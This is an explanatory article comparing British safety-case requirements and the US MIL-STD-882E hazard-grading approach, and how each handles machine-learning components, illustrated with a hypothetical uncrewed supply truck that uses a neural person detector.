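# Defence safety cases and machine learning components

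## What a safety case is and how defence came to require it

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for believing that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. British defence contractors write safety cases for ships, vehicles and software, and Ministry of Defence officials rely on them when deciding whether to put the equipment into use. Other countries decide differently. The US military, for example, grades each hazard and requires an official to sign for the risk that remains. Both approaches were developed for equipment whose designers could write down what every part was supposed to do. Many newer military systems contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written program logic, and the older methods suit these components badly. The problem extends beyond defence, because developers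 of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) have also begun to write safety cases.

### An uncrewed supply truck

A hypothetical uncrewed truck carries supplies between warehouses on a military base, following mapped roads at low speed. A neural network processes each image from a forward-facing camera to find people. When the network detects a person in the truck's path, ordinary software applies the brakes. This person detector is the learned component, and everything else, including the brake controller, is conventional engineering.

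Engineers build such a detector by collecting many thousands of images of roads like those on the base and having people draw a box around every person in them. The network is a long chain of arithmetic operations containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For each image it outputs boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly that patch of the image matches a person. The weights start out random, so the first boxes are useless. A training program compares them with the human labels, computes a single number for the size of the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this across the whole collection many times, so the network learns to detect people without anyone writing down what a person looks like. During training, the engineers also test the network on images they have held back. They then choose a threshold score above which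 the truck brakes. With a lower threshold, the truck misses fewer people but makes more needless stops.

The engineers must also state where the detector is supposed to work. An operational design domain is the set of conditions of use for which a component has been designed and shown to work. For the truck, it might be paved roads inside the fence, speeds up to 20 km/h, daylight, and no fog or snow. The training images are only a sample of the conditions in the domain. The domain can include soldiers crouching in camouflage even if nobody photographed any, and the detector would then have had almost nothing from which to learn to recognise them.

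### Hazard, risk and the ALARP test

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to an accident. One hazard of the truck is that it is moving towards a person and the brakes have received no command, and the accident would be the collision. The detector's failure to report the person is an earlier cause. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Def Stan 00-056, 2023) calls this a failure mode, meaning an unintended behaviour of a part that could be hazardous once the part is inside a larger system. Missing the same person would do no harm in a program that sorts holiday photographs, so nobody can work out the risk from the detector alone.

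Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The Ministry of Defence gives contractors an order of preference for reducing it. They should first try to eliminate the hazard, for instance by closing the truck's roads to pedestrians, then to substitute something less dangerous, then to add engineering controls such as a bumper switch. Procedures, protective clothing and monitoring come last. The risk that remains once the chosen measures are in place is called residual risk.

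Employers in Britain have to make that remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), not zero. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), an earlier edition, has the fuller definition: a risk is ALARP when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A buyer may therefore drop a safety measure only when it costs far more than it gains, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis would drop it as soon as the cost exceeded the gain. The definition gives no figure for how much larger the cost must be. Cost here includes lost military capability as well as money. Slowing the truck to walking pace would make it safer, but if it then delivered half as many supplies, that loss would count as a cost.

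How much a contractor has to show depends on which of three bands the risk falls into.

- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is low enough that following current codes, standards and good practice can be sufficient demonstration. In the 2007 edition the ministry did not ask for an ALARP demonstration in this band at all.
- **Tolerable if ALARP.** Good practice is only the start. The contractor must add risk reduction measures and show that going further would be grossly disproportionate.
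- **Intolerable.** The risk must come down whatever the cost. The 2007 edition left room for exceptional circumstances.

ALARP and tolerability are separate tests. A team can do everything reasonably practicable and still be left with a risk that is too high. Rank and appointment determine who may judge that and accept the risk. The lowest band helps the truck less than it seems to, because the band's short route depends on settled codes and good practice, and the Ministry of Defence warns that these may still be changing quickly for novel technologies.

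### Claim, argument and evidence

The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, gives a small worked example. The claim is that aircrew are competent for a defined task. The argument is that they have qualified, have flown recently enough to stay in practice, and are periodically assessed. Each of these reasons becomes a smaller claim with its own argument. For example, the argument that aircrew are in practice is that a supervisor compares each person's flying record with a stated minimum before every flight. The evidence is the written order that contains the minimum, proof that the squadron's tracking tool is accurate, and proof that supervisors check logbooks each month.

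A logbook is good evidence only while people keep it up to date, so the Military Aviation Authority wants evidence of activities as well as documents. It also borrows the safety researcher Tim Kelly's point that an argument is unfounded without evidence, and evidence is unexplained without an argument. Kelly thinks unexplained evidence is the more common fault, because engineers collect many test reports without explaining why they show that a system is safe.

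A safety case must also argue that a system is safe for a particular use under stated conditions. "The truck is safe" is too vague to support, but a team can break down a claim such as "The truck is acceptably safe when carrying supplies on these roads, at these speeds, in daylight." If a commander later wants to run the truck at night, the old argument clearly does not cover it. Whoever makes the claim bears the burden of proof. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006, compared a safety case to a legal case with no presumption of innocence, in which the system counts as unsafe until the case shows otherwise.

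Large arguments are hard to follow in prose, so engineers often draw them. The two main notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard. In GSN, rectangles contain claims, parallelograms explain how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, circles point to evidence, and other symbols show context and assumptions. CAE uses the three kinds of node in its name. The choice of notation matters less than who develops the argument. The Military Aviation Authority drew its own example in PowerPoint, and it puts more trust in an argument built by a team that includes operators and maintainers than in one built by a single expert in the diagramming software.

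Arguments also differ in strength. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the Acquisition Safety and Environmental Management System (ASEMS) for the ministry's equipment buyers, ranks deductive arguments first, because their conclusions are already implicit in the evidence. Inductive arguments, which extrapolate beyond the evidence, come second, and arguments from expert judgement or custom come last. An argument from the truck detector's test results is inductive, because the results describe the images in the test, while the claim is about people the camera has not yet recorded.

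### From nuclear licences to Def Stan 00-056

According to the Military Aviation Authority, each British industry for a long time had its own safety regulations, which officials wrote after accidents and which prescribed particular solutions to known dangers. Nuclear power was an early exception, because the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 introduced a licensing regime that required operators to produce safety cases. The wider change came with the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which grew out of a review that Lord Robens began in 1970. The Act set goals and left employers to work out how to meet them. It did not require safety cases, but hazardous industries adopted them to show compliance. In July 1988 fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry led to regulations in 1992 that made safety cases compulsory offshore. Cullen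 described the safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities".

Defence had by then moved in the same direction, partly because of software. Bloomfield and Bishop (2010) count the Ministry of Defence among the pioneers in the use of critical software. On 5 April 1991 the ministry published two interim standards, 00-55 for safety-related software and 00-56 for analysing the hazards of the computers and programmable electronics in defence equipment. The full edition of 00-56, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Ministry of Defence, 1996), followed in December 1996 and widened the standard to the safety management of whole systems. The full edition of 00-55, *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (Ministry of Defence, 1997), followed in August 1997.

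The software standard was prescriptive. Developers of the most critical software had to specify it in mathematical notation and verify the code against that specification. An inspector can easily check whether a supplier has used a required method, but the rule-writers must keep pace with the technology, and following the method does not by itself show that the product is safe.

In December 2004 the Ministry of Defence changed its approach with an interim third issue of 00-56, which it confirmed with minor changes in 2007. The ministry now listed objectives and left the choice of techniques largely to the contractor, who had to justify it. The evidence had to match the risk, the complexity of the system and "the unfamiliarity of the circumstances involved". The ministry moved guidance on complex electronics into a non-mandatory second part. A separate software standard later returned in a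 new form. *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from DE&S, the ministry's procurement arm, announced an interim 00-55 for "programmable elements", the defence term for software or programmable hardware within a system.

Issue 8 of Part 1, dated 14 October 2023, mainly changed every "should" to "shall". The Ministry of Defence said this was to avoid commercial ambiguity. A contractor could previously treat a "should" as advice. The ministry can still agree with a contractor to alter or waive clauses, a process called tailoring, so the new wording does not make every clause binding. A table in Part 2 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) marks each clause as mandatory or tailorable. For example, a contractor must deliver a safety case report, but delivery of a hazard log report is tailorable.

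The October 2023 editions of the Ministry of Defence's Part 1 and Part 2 seem to be the latest, and a commercial standards catalogue lists both as current. The policy above the standard is newer. The ministry's *JSP 815 Defence Safety Management System* (2026), revised in September, again describes the ministry's approach as goal-based and makes risk assessments and safety cases one of twelve elements that its organisations must cover. BSI's *BS EN IEC 63187-1 Systems engineering* (2025) is a draft of an international counterpart to the standard, on the safety of complex systems in defence programmes.

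### What the contractor writes and what the ministry receives

Def Stan 00-056 binds a company only through a contract. The ministry invites tenders and states what it needs. Bidders reply with a clause-by-clause statement of compliance and normally a draft safety management plan, which covers who will do what safety work, when and by which methods. The contract then sets the scope of supply, which is what the contractor hands over, including documents. It also sets the scope of analysis, which is what the contractor must examine for safety and can be wider or narrower than the scope of supply. A company that integrates other firms' equipment may have to analyse parts it never made.

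Within that scope, the contractor does the engineering and usually writes the safety case, but the Ministry of Defence owns it. Only the ministry can accept risk to life, and only a named official, the accountable person, can judge that a risk is ALARP and tolerable. ASEMS adds that a contractor should not write the case in isolation, because the ministry and the users know how people will operate the equipment in practice.

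Owning a safety case does not guarantee having a copy of it. The case draws on the "information set", which is all the safety information a contractor produces and must be complete enough for others to review and repeat the safety-relevant design and analysis. The Ministry of Defence notes that neither the case nor the information set need be a deliverable, and that if it wants another company to take over support, the contract must explicitly provide for delivery of the case. This is a practical worry for the truck, because repeating the analysis of a learned component could require the training images, labels and training settings. The Ministry of Defence singles out machine learning as a source of large, fast-changing data sets that call for early agreement on access.

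The Ministry of Defence normally receives a set of summaries for different readers. The safety case report goes to the official responsible for the purchase, and a short command summary goes to whoever manages the risk in service. An "information set safety summary" goes to the engineers who will build the product into something larger. The ministry's example of the last is an off-the-shelf winch. Its maker can list load limits, ways it might jam and the danger of trapped hands, but does not know whether the winch will lower a lifeboat or move stores between ships. The maker therefore supplies a summary, and the full case belongs to the lifeboat system. A firm that sold only the person detector would be in the same position.

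### Case, report, log and certificate

Four kinds of document are easy to confuse.

| Document | What it contains | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The whole argument and all the evidence behind it | Supports the judgement that the system is safe for a stated use |
| Safety case report | A summary of the case at one date, with its assumptions, limits and gaps | Gives officials something to review and sign |
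| Hazard log | A running record of hazards, possible accidents and the state of each control | Tracks the work, and forms part of the case |
| Certificate of compliance | An authority's confirmation that a product meets a named requirement | Serves as one item of evidence in the case |

Officials approve the safety case report. ASEMS explains that they cannot approve the case itself because the body of evidence keeps changing, while a report describes it at one point in time. New reports are due at milestones such as the start of trials or entry into service. Between reports, people should keep trying to refute the case. Counter-evidence, meaning evidence that a system may not meet its safety requirements, can come from an accident, a test or a change in how the equipment is used. If it is serious enough, the ministry may have to withdraw the system. The conclusion may also be that the system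 is not safe enough. ASEMS treats that as a valid result, best reached before the ministry has spent much money.

A hazard log can be complete without containing an argument, because it records which controls exist but not why they are enough together. A certificate covers even less, though the Ministry of Defence accepts that compliance with a regulation or standard can be sufficient to meet a safety requirement. A certificate for the truck's brakes would show that they stop a vehicle of that weight within the required distance, but not that the detector sends the command to brake in time.

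## How the US standard grades hazards and software

The US military deals with the same kinds of hazard without requiring a safety case. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, requires engineers to list each hazard, grade its risk, reduce that risk and check that the reduction worked. An official then signs for the remaining risk, and a higher grade requires a more senior official. The standard also contains 25 optional tasks. If a contract cites the standard without naming any of these tasks, the contractor must follow only the definitions and general requirements, which include the grading tables.

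### Severity, probability and the matrix

Engineers first consider the accident a hazard could lead to, which the Department of Defense calls a mishap, and place it in one of four severity categories. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill or totally disable someone, or cost $10 million or more. Critical mishaps include those that could cause permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or losses of at least $1 million. A Marginal mishap could make someone miss a day's work or cost the government at least $100,000, and anything smaller is Negligible. Each category also has its own criteria for environmental damage, and meeting any one criterion is enough to place a mishap in that category.

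The engineers then judge how likely the mishap is. The department defines the probability levels in words. "Occasional", for example, means likely to occur sometime in the life of an item. The department also offers example figures for programmes that have suitable data. Severity and probability together determine the risk level.

| Probability | Example figure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
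|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | Cannot occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

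The supply truck's main hazard, moving towards a person with no command to the brakes, belongs in the Catastrophic column because a collision at 20 km/h could kill. That column has no Low cell, so the risk stays at Medium or above unless the engineers eliminate the hazard. Ordering soldiers to keep off the road would not eliminate it, because the department does not let training, warnings or protective equipment move a hazard to Eliminated. The department also tells programmes to avoid relying on such measures alone when a mishap could be Catastrophic or Critical.

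Choosing the row is harder. Suppose the engineers expect one fatal collision for every 10 million km driven, and each truck will cover 50,000 km in its life. The chance of a fatal collision during one truck's life is then 1 in 200, which is Occasional, and the risk is High. Per kilometre, the same estimate is 1 in 10 million, which is Improbable, and the risk is Medium. The department's example figures allow either basis, although its verbal definitions refer to the life of an item, which supports using the first. Programmes must document the numerical definitions they use, and readers need those definitions to interpret a grade. The rows are also wide. Remote covers a thousandfold range of probabilities, so a team could make the truck hundreds of times safer without changing its grade.

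### Why software has its own tables

Engineers can estimate how often a brake will fail from the records of similar brakes. The Department of Defense considers this difficult at best for a single software function, because most software is specific to one application and the failure history of other programs does not apply to it. The department therefore starts by assessing how much control the software has over the hardware, instead of how likely it is to fail. These rules also apply to neural networks, because the department's definition of software includes computer data as well as instructions, which covers a network's weights.

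Engineers start with a functional hazard analysis, in which they list the system's functions and ask what would happen if each one failed, acted at the wrong time or worked badly. One of the truck's functions is detecting people and commanding the brakes. The engineers then give the function a software control category from 1 to 5 and combine it with the severity of the mishap to get a software criticality index. The right-hand column below applies when a mishap could be Catastrophic.

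| Software control category | How the truck's detector could fall into it | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The detector alone decides whether the truck brakes, and nothing else can step in | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | A separate laser scanner has time to stop the truck if the detector misses someone | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | A remote operator must confirm each movement, and several independent safeguards cover each dangerous condition | 2 |
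| 4. Influential | A remote driver steers and brakes, and does not need the detector's boxes on the screen to avoid people | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | The detector only counts pedestrians for a traffic survey | 5 |

The truck's detector, as first described, is in category 1. A bumper switch probably would not move it to category 2, because the switch acts only after the truck has touched someone. The index also depends on severity. If the worst injury the truck could cause were Marginal, the category 1 detector would have an index of 3.

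The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the development and checking tasks the software needs. At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 does not require code analysis, and index 3 also omits design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing further. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, 2018) describes each task in detail.

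An index of 1 means that the team must spend more effort on analysis and testing, not that the design is unsafe. The index is assigned before anyone has considered how likely the software is to cause a mishap. For the same reason, the detector's index in the table stays at 1 when the laser scanner is added. The scanner makes a fatal collision less likely, which could improve the truck's grade in the risk matrix, but the team has just as much software work to do.

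### When the required work cannot be done

A team with an index 1 detector can describe its architecture and test it extensively, but cannot trace its behaviour to a written requirement for what a person looks like, because none exists. Code analysis covers the fairly short program that performs the network's arithmetic, but almost everything that matters about the detector is in its millions of weights. Sivapragas and Edwards, who work on Navy weapon safety, similarly argued in 2021 that engineers could not analyse trained systems with the methods then available.

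Under a Department of Defense rule, if the required tasks are unspecified or incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk at a level fixed by the index: High for index 1, Serious for 2, Medium for 3 and Low for 4. The programme manager, the government official in charge, must then decide whether to pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept the risk.

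More time and money will usually get the tasks done for conventional software, but money may not help with the detector, because there is no agreed way to do some of them. The remaining options are to formally accept a High risk or change the design. If the army gave the truck a remote driver and used the detector only as an aid, the index would rise to 3 and the same shortfall would count as Medium. The rule therefore gives designers a reason to limit what a learned component controls.

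The High grade in this case is a default, so a detector that misses one person in ten would get the same grade as one that misses one in 100,000 if the same tasks were incomplete. This is crude, but unlike a blank entry, it prevents an official from mistaking missing analysis for evidence of safety.

Finishing the tasks does not make the risk Low either. The last step of the software method, according to 2012 slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, is to use the results to reassess the original hazard. An appendix to the standard gives optional guidance on how to do this. Engineers grade a software defect by how many independent safeguards remain to prevent it from causing a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The risk is High with no safeguards left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three.

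This scale suits the truck fairly well. Suppose tests show that the detector misses crouching soldiers in camouflage. The team can count the remaining safeguards without knowing why it misses them. If nothing else can stop the truck, the risk is High. With a laser scanner it is Serious, and with a scanner and a remote supervisor who can press a stop button it is Medium. However, the count is reliable only if the safeguards are independent, and a supervisor who watches the same camera feed as the detector may overlook the same soldier.

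### A risk grade or an argument

A British contractor has to argue that the truck is safe enough for its stated use, whereas an American contractor has to follow a process and report a grade for each hazard. A US programme produces evidence and reasons, but the mandatory part of 882E does not require anyone to combine them into a single case for the whole system.

The American approach makes hazards easier to compare. A manager with forty hazards can see which are rated High, and two suppliers who use the same tables should mean roughly the same thing by that rating. The process also gives the government a record it can use. The contractor and the government must both have access to the hazard tracking system, and the government keeps rights to its data and to the supporting studies and test results. A British safety case, by contrast, may never reach the Ministry of Defence unless the contract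 provides for delivery.

The weakness of the standard's tasks is that they measure effort. They raise confidence in software when experience has shown that they find dangerous faults, and there is little such experience with neural networks. A safety case requires the supplier to explain why the evidence supports the claim, so reviewers can at least challenge weak reasoning. It can also include evidence that rule-writers did not foresee, which is useful for new technology. But it relies on reviewers who are able and willing to find flaws, and two safety cases are hard to compare.

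The two approaches also differ on when to stop reducing risk. The Department of Defense wants risk reduced to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". The British ALARP test is stricter on paper, because it allows developers to stop only when the effort and expense of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

The contrast should not be overstated. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (LaRue and Ruiz, 2025) treats 882E as less prescriptive than ISO 26262, which car makers use for electrical and electronic systems, and proposes borrowing safety measures from the car standard. An American programme is also free to write a safety argument. This may be the most useful thing to do for a team that cannot finish its rigour tasks, because the official who has to accept a High risk will want to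 know what the evidence does show.

### How the services have responded to learned components

The US Air Force has dealt with the question through the airworthiness criteria in a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, which its engineers use to certify aircraft. Section 15 covers computer systems and software. In October 2022 the Air Force issued advisory AA-22-02, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*. "Complex functions" is its term for software that relies on adaptive or learning algorithms and training instead of pre-programmed behaviour. The Air Force warned that such designs typically do not meet all of Section 15's verification expectations, because their operation can be non-deterministic and the usual tests and analyses may not be enough.

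The advisory does not forbid learned components in safety-critical roles. The US Air Force told programme offices that they may have to develop special architectures and agree a tailored set of standards and ways of showing compliance, and that they should consult its specialists early. It did not specify what the tailored set should contain. Under a separate US Air Force airworthiness bulletin, the compliance report must include the hazards and risks that come with any criteria the aircraft does not meet. This resembles the 882E rule for unfinished software tasks, because in both cases the shortfall is recorded as a risk.

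Navy engineers have tried to fit learned components into the existing tables. Sivapragas and Edwards used functional hazard analysis to apply the software control categories to AI functions. Assigning these categories still works fairly well for machine learning because it depends on what a function does in the system, not how engineers built it. The Marine Corps' ground-based surveillance system uses machine learning to detect people and vehicles in video. If operators treat its output as one source of information among several, it might be in category 4, while a very similar network controlling a truck's brakes would be in category 1.

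It is harder to decide what to do once the index is known. NAVAIR (2021), the Navy's air systems command, compared a learned component to a trained person. With the right training, either will succeed most of the time, so those who set the requirements have to define how likely success must be. The comparison does not apply to traditional code. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) presents fourteen rigour tasks written specifically for AI. They cover requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing, which closely match the headings in 882E. Between four and nine tasks apply at each stage. Each task consists of questions that developers use to judge the component's safety and reliability. One worked example is a pair of autonomous robots that deliver a package.

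If a service approved a list like this as its required level of rigour, the detector's team could complete the listed tasks and avoid the automatic High grade. The department allows this kind of tailoring as long as the result meets or exceeds the original tasks. But the truck would be safer only if the new tasks found dangerous faults, and having a list is not evidence that they do.

Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, described where those faults might come from. Green, a Navy safety engineer giving his own views, drew on work by Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School. The causes during development include mislabelled images, training data that leaves out rare situations, and a model optimised for the wrong objective. An engineer would find none of these by reading the truck's code. Green also reported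 proposals to carry out hazard analysis on the training data with the data scientists, starting early enough to influence what data the programme collects. For the truck, someone might then notice the lack of crouching soldiers before training rather than after an accident.

Mutuel (2024) also judged that current safety requirements are probably not suited to AI-enabled systems, in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the safety office of the Army's aviation and missile command.

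### The unfinished revision of 882E

The 2012 text contains no guidance on machine learning. Air Force Materiel Command, which maintains the standard, drafted a successor, 882F, in January 2021. According to Green, the draft's cover letter said that software hazard analysis had for years assumed deterministic software, and called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft added machine learning to the software assurance process and defined some AI safety tasks for contractors. The drafters also planned an AI criticality index, a counterpart to the software index, but had not finished it.

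The draft then stalled over whether the military should have its own standard at all, since US law requires federal agencies to use non-government standards where practical. In February 2021 defence standardisation officials decided to set up a joint working group to examine the question. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reported that the group identified 31 possible replacements and found only one worth a full evaluation, an industry standard called GEIA-STD-0010. The group rejected it in December 2022. Among other faults, it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone to approve a risk before exposing people to it.

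The only official amendment so far, Change 1 of September 2023, did not address AI. According to Hales, it mainly added material on reducing harm to civilians in military operations, along with minor updates.

DeLuca and Vega (2024), from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the working group's technical team had found 62 gaps in 882E by October 2024. They did not list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern machine learning. The department could still cancel the standard. If it kept the standard, the Air Force would prepare and publish 882F in increments and then decide what should go into an 882G.

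The department does not seem to have published 882F since. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a commercial standards catalogue, lists Change 1 as the current version. A US Air Force (2026) supplement for one of its test centres, dated 1 May, still uses Change 1, with its own tailored software matrix. Neither source would show an edition published in the last few months. Unless there is one, the standard in force still has no provisions on AI, and a programme with a learned component has to agree its own rigour tasks or record the missing work as risk.

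## What is lost when behaviour is learned and not specified

Many of the software tasks that developers of a learned component cannot finish depend on requirements traceability, which is the ability to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and back again. Engineers can do this for the supply truck's brake controller, but they can trace the requirements for its person detector only part of the way.

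### The chain from requirement to test

The Ministry of Defence's policy directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) sets out the conventional chain from requirements to tested code. A system-level requirement states what the whole system must do. Engineers assign part of that job to software in high-level requirements, which state what the software is supposed to do, and then write low-level requirements, which state how it will do it. Programmers write code to match, and testers check it.

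The truck's system-level requirement might be to stop before reaching any person in its path. At 20 km/h, the truck covers about 5.6 metres a second. Suppose the brakes grip half a second after the camera takes an image, then slow the truck by 5 metres per second every second. The truck travels 2.8 metres before braking and 3.1 metres while braking, or 5.9 metres in all. Engineers might therefore require the detector to report people at 10 metres or more, to leave a margin.

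| Level | Brake controller | Person detector |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirement | Command full braking within 0.1 seconds of a detection | Report every person in the truck's path at 10 metres or more |
| Low-level requirement | Read the detector's output every 0.02 seconds, and set the brake command to maximum if any score in the path exceeds the threshold | Nobody can write one |
| Implementation | A few lines of code | Millions of weights set by training |
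| Test | Send scores just above and just below the threshold, and time the command | Run the detector on held-back images and count the people it misses |

Reviewers can follow the links from requirements to code and tests to check that every requirement has both, then follow them back to check that every line of code serves a requirement. If they find a line that delays braking by a fifth of a second and no requirement calls for it, the team can remove it before the truck moves.

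In Def Stan 00-056, the Ministry of Defence requires contractors to link each safety requirement to its source, such as a hazard or a law. Contractors must also record evidence that the requirements are complete, consistent, correct and unambiguous. The ministry warns that lost or imprecise traceability can seriously undermine the hazard log, and therefore the safety case.

### Where the chain breaks

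An engineer might try to fill the empty cell with "a person is an upright shape between one and two metres tall, with two legs". This definition excludes a crouching soldier and anyone standing behind a crate, it might include a signpost with two supports, and adding more rules would bring more exceptions. According to the Ministry of Defence, machine learning often loses traceability in both directions at this level.

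The closest thing to a written definition of "person" is usually the instructions for the people who draw boxes on the training images. The instructions might specify whether a driver behind a windscreen or an arm sticking out from behind a door counts as a person. They cover only the doubtful cases, because their readers already know what a person looks like.

The links from the implementation back to the requirements are missing too. No requirement explains the value of any single weight in the network, and nobody can tell by looking at a weight whether the detector needs it to recognise crouching people.

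Code coverage, a standard check on conventional software, also loses most of its meaning. Testers measure how much of the code their tests have executed, because an unexecuted line points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that nobody needs. A typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. Testing it on a single photograph of an empty road can therefore execute nearly every line of its code without checking whether it can find a person. In JSP 936 the ministry suggests several other measures, including how much of the operational design domain the tests cover. Domain coverage would be more useful for the truck, but it would reveal a lack of crouching soldiers only if someone had listed them as part of the domain.

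### Whether the usual assurance has to fail

The argument that learned components defeat the usual assurance has three premises:

1. Assurance needs traceability from requirements to implementation.
2. Traceability needs requirements that engineers can break down into low-level ones.
3. Learned behaviour does not break down in this way.

Premise 1 describes the usual method accurately but is too strong as a general rule. The Ministry of Defence wants traceability because, without it, nobody can tell how the results of low-level work help to show that a system meets its requirements, but other evidence might show that the system meets them. The ministry also accepts that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable, and thinks this may be a key difference between assuring AI and traditional software. At ten images a second, the truck's camera takes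 about eight images between the 10-metre point and the last moment when braking would still work. Missing a person in one image does no harm if the detector finds them in the next. However, whatever hid a soldier in the first image will probably hide them in the second, so the extra images help less than they seem to.

Premise 2 leaves out another way to break requirements down. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart of Airbus Defence and Space, works through a hypothetical network that finds a receiving aircraft in a tanker's camera images during refuelling. One system requirement is that the network must work in clear and cloudy skies. The paper refines this into four lighting conditions: sunny morning, cloudy morning, sunny afternoon and cloudy afternoon. It then requires each condition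 to make up a quarter of the images in the main data sets, and each image to carry a record of its lighting. A reviewer can trace the system requirement to the data and back, and could, for example, ask why there are no images from dusk.

However, the links end at the data. Testing must still show whether the network has learned to find aircraft on a cloudy afternoon. The performance requirement in the example is an average over a whole test set, and an average can hide rare failures. If one person in a thousand in the truck's test images is crouching, a detector that misses every crouching person could still find 99.9% of people. The refuelling example also rests on the assumption that a failure would have at most minor safety effects, which is not true of the truck.

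Premise 3 is true of the network but not of everything around it. In the refuelling example, ordinary code shrinks each image before the network processes it and afterwards converts the boxes back to the original scale. Engineers can and should specify both steps exactly, because a scaling error could place a person beside the road instead of on it. Whether the premise holds also depends on the technique. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a French industrial and research group, rated linear models as easy to interpret and suited to mathematical proof, but poor at complex problems. Neural networks handle data such as images much better, which is why engineers accept the loss of traceability.

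A common and correct reply to this argument is that conventional specifications are incomplete too. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Code of Practice (DCOP) 109 Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), guidance for weapons and explosives, lists poor requirements capture among the causes of bugs. It also warns that testing can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain, since most programs are too complex to test fully. The ministry's answer is a rigorous development process.

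The reply shows that conventional assurance was never complete, but two differences remain. The brake controller's specification may omit some unusual events, but the detector's specification does not define even its main function. The detector is also harder to repair without side effects. When engineers find a gap in the brake controller, they can write the missing requirement, change a few lines and trace what else those lines affect. To repair the detector, they add images and retrain it, which can change any of its weights. The ministry's JSP 936 therefore requires tests of both old and new behaviour after retraining, partly to detect "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses something it had learned.

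The argument therefore shows that the usual software assurance is inadequate for the learned part of a system, but it does not rule out other kinds of assurance.

### How UK rules word the exception

In a note to clause 9.3 of Def Stan 00-056, the Ministry of Defence accepts that a contractor using machine learning might be unable to track requirements directly through to implementation. The contractor must then maintain "the intent of the decomposed requirement" and document the approach in the safety management plan. In a note to clause 9.4, the ministry calls for alternative arguments about how the software implements the safety requirements, so that the hazard log remains valid.

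This exception covers only the link between requirements and software. The contractor must still trace each safety requirement to its hazard or other source, and must provide evidence that the system meets it. Nothing about machine learning prevents the contractor from tracing requirements to their sources.

The fifth issue of the companion software standard, Def Stan 00-055, has six objectives, and the Ministry of Defence repeats them in its guidance for weapons. The right-hand column applies them to the truck.

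| Objective | Possible application to the person detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Define safety requirements that manage the software's contribution to hazards | Report people in the path at 10 metres or more |
| 2. Preserve the intent of those requirements while breaking them down | Link the requirement to particular images, labels and tests |
| 3. Demonstrate that the software satisfies them | Measure missed people across the operational design domain |
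| 4. Identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including the generation and use of data | Search for mislabelled images, and add a laser scanner |
| 5. Match confidence in the other objectives to the software's contribution to risk | Obtain strong evidence, because a missed person could die |
| 6. Address the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour | Fix the weights before the truck enters service |

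Objective 2 is about intent, so a learned component can in principle meet it without low-level requirements. The supplier must also propose an open standard for the development process, because the ministry has no military one. The ministry has already adopted IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and the aviation standards DO-178 and DO-254. In 2025, de Cacqueray and colleagues judged that current standards did not cover the shift from rules to data, and a civil aviation standard for machine learning was still in preparation. A supplier who picks an existing standard therefore has to work out how to fill the gap and get the accountable person to agree.

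JSP 936 has the most detailed rules. Where engineers can break a requirement down, they should trace it as usual. Where the system learns the behaviour, they must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. That requirement must also describe the operating context, including how the training and test data should be distributed. For the truck, it might specify what share of the images should show crouching people, deep shadow or overcast light.

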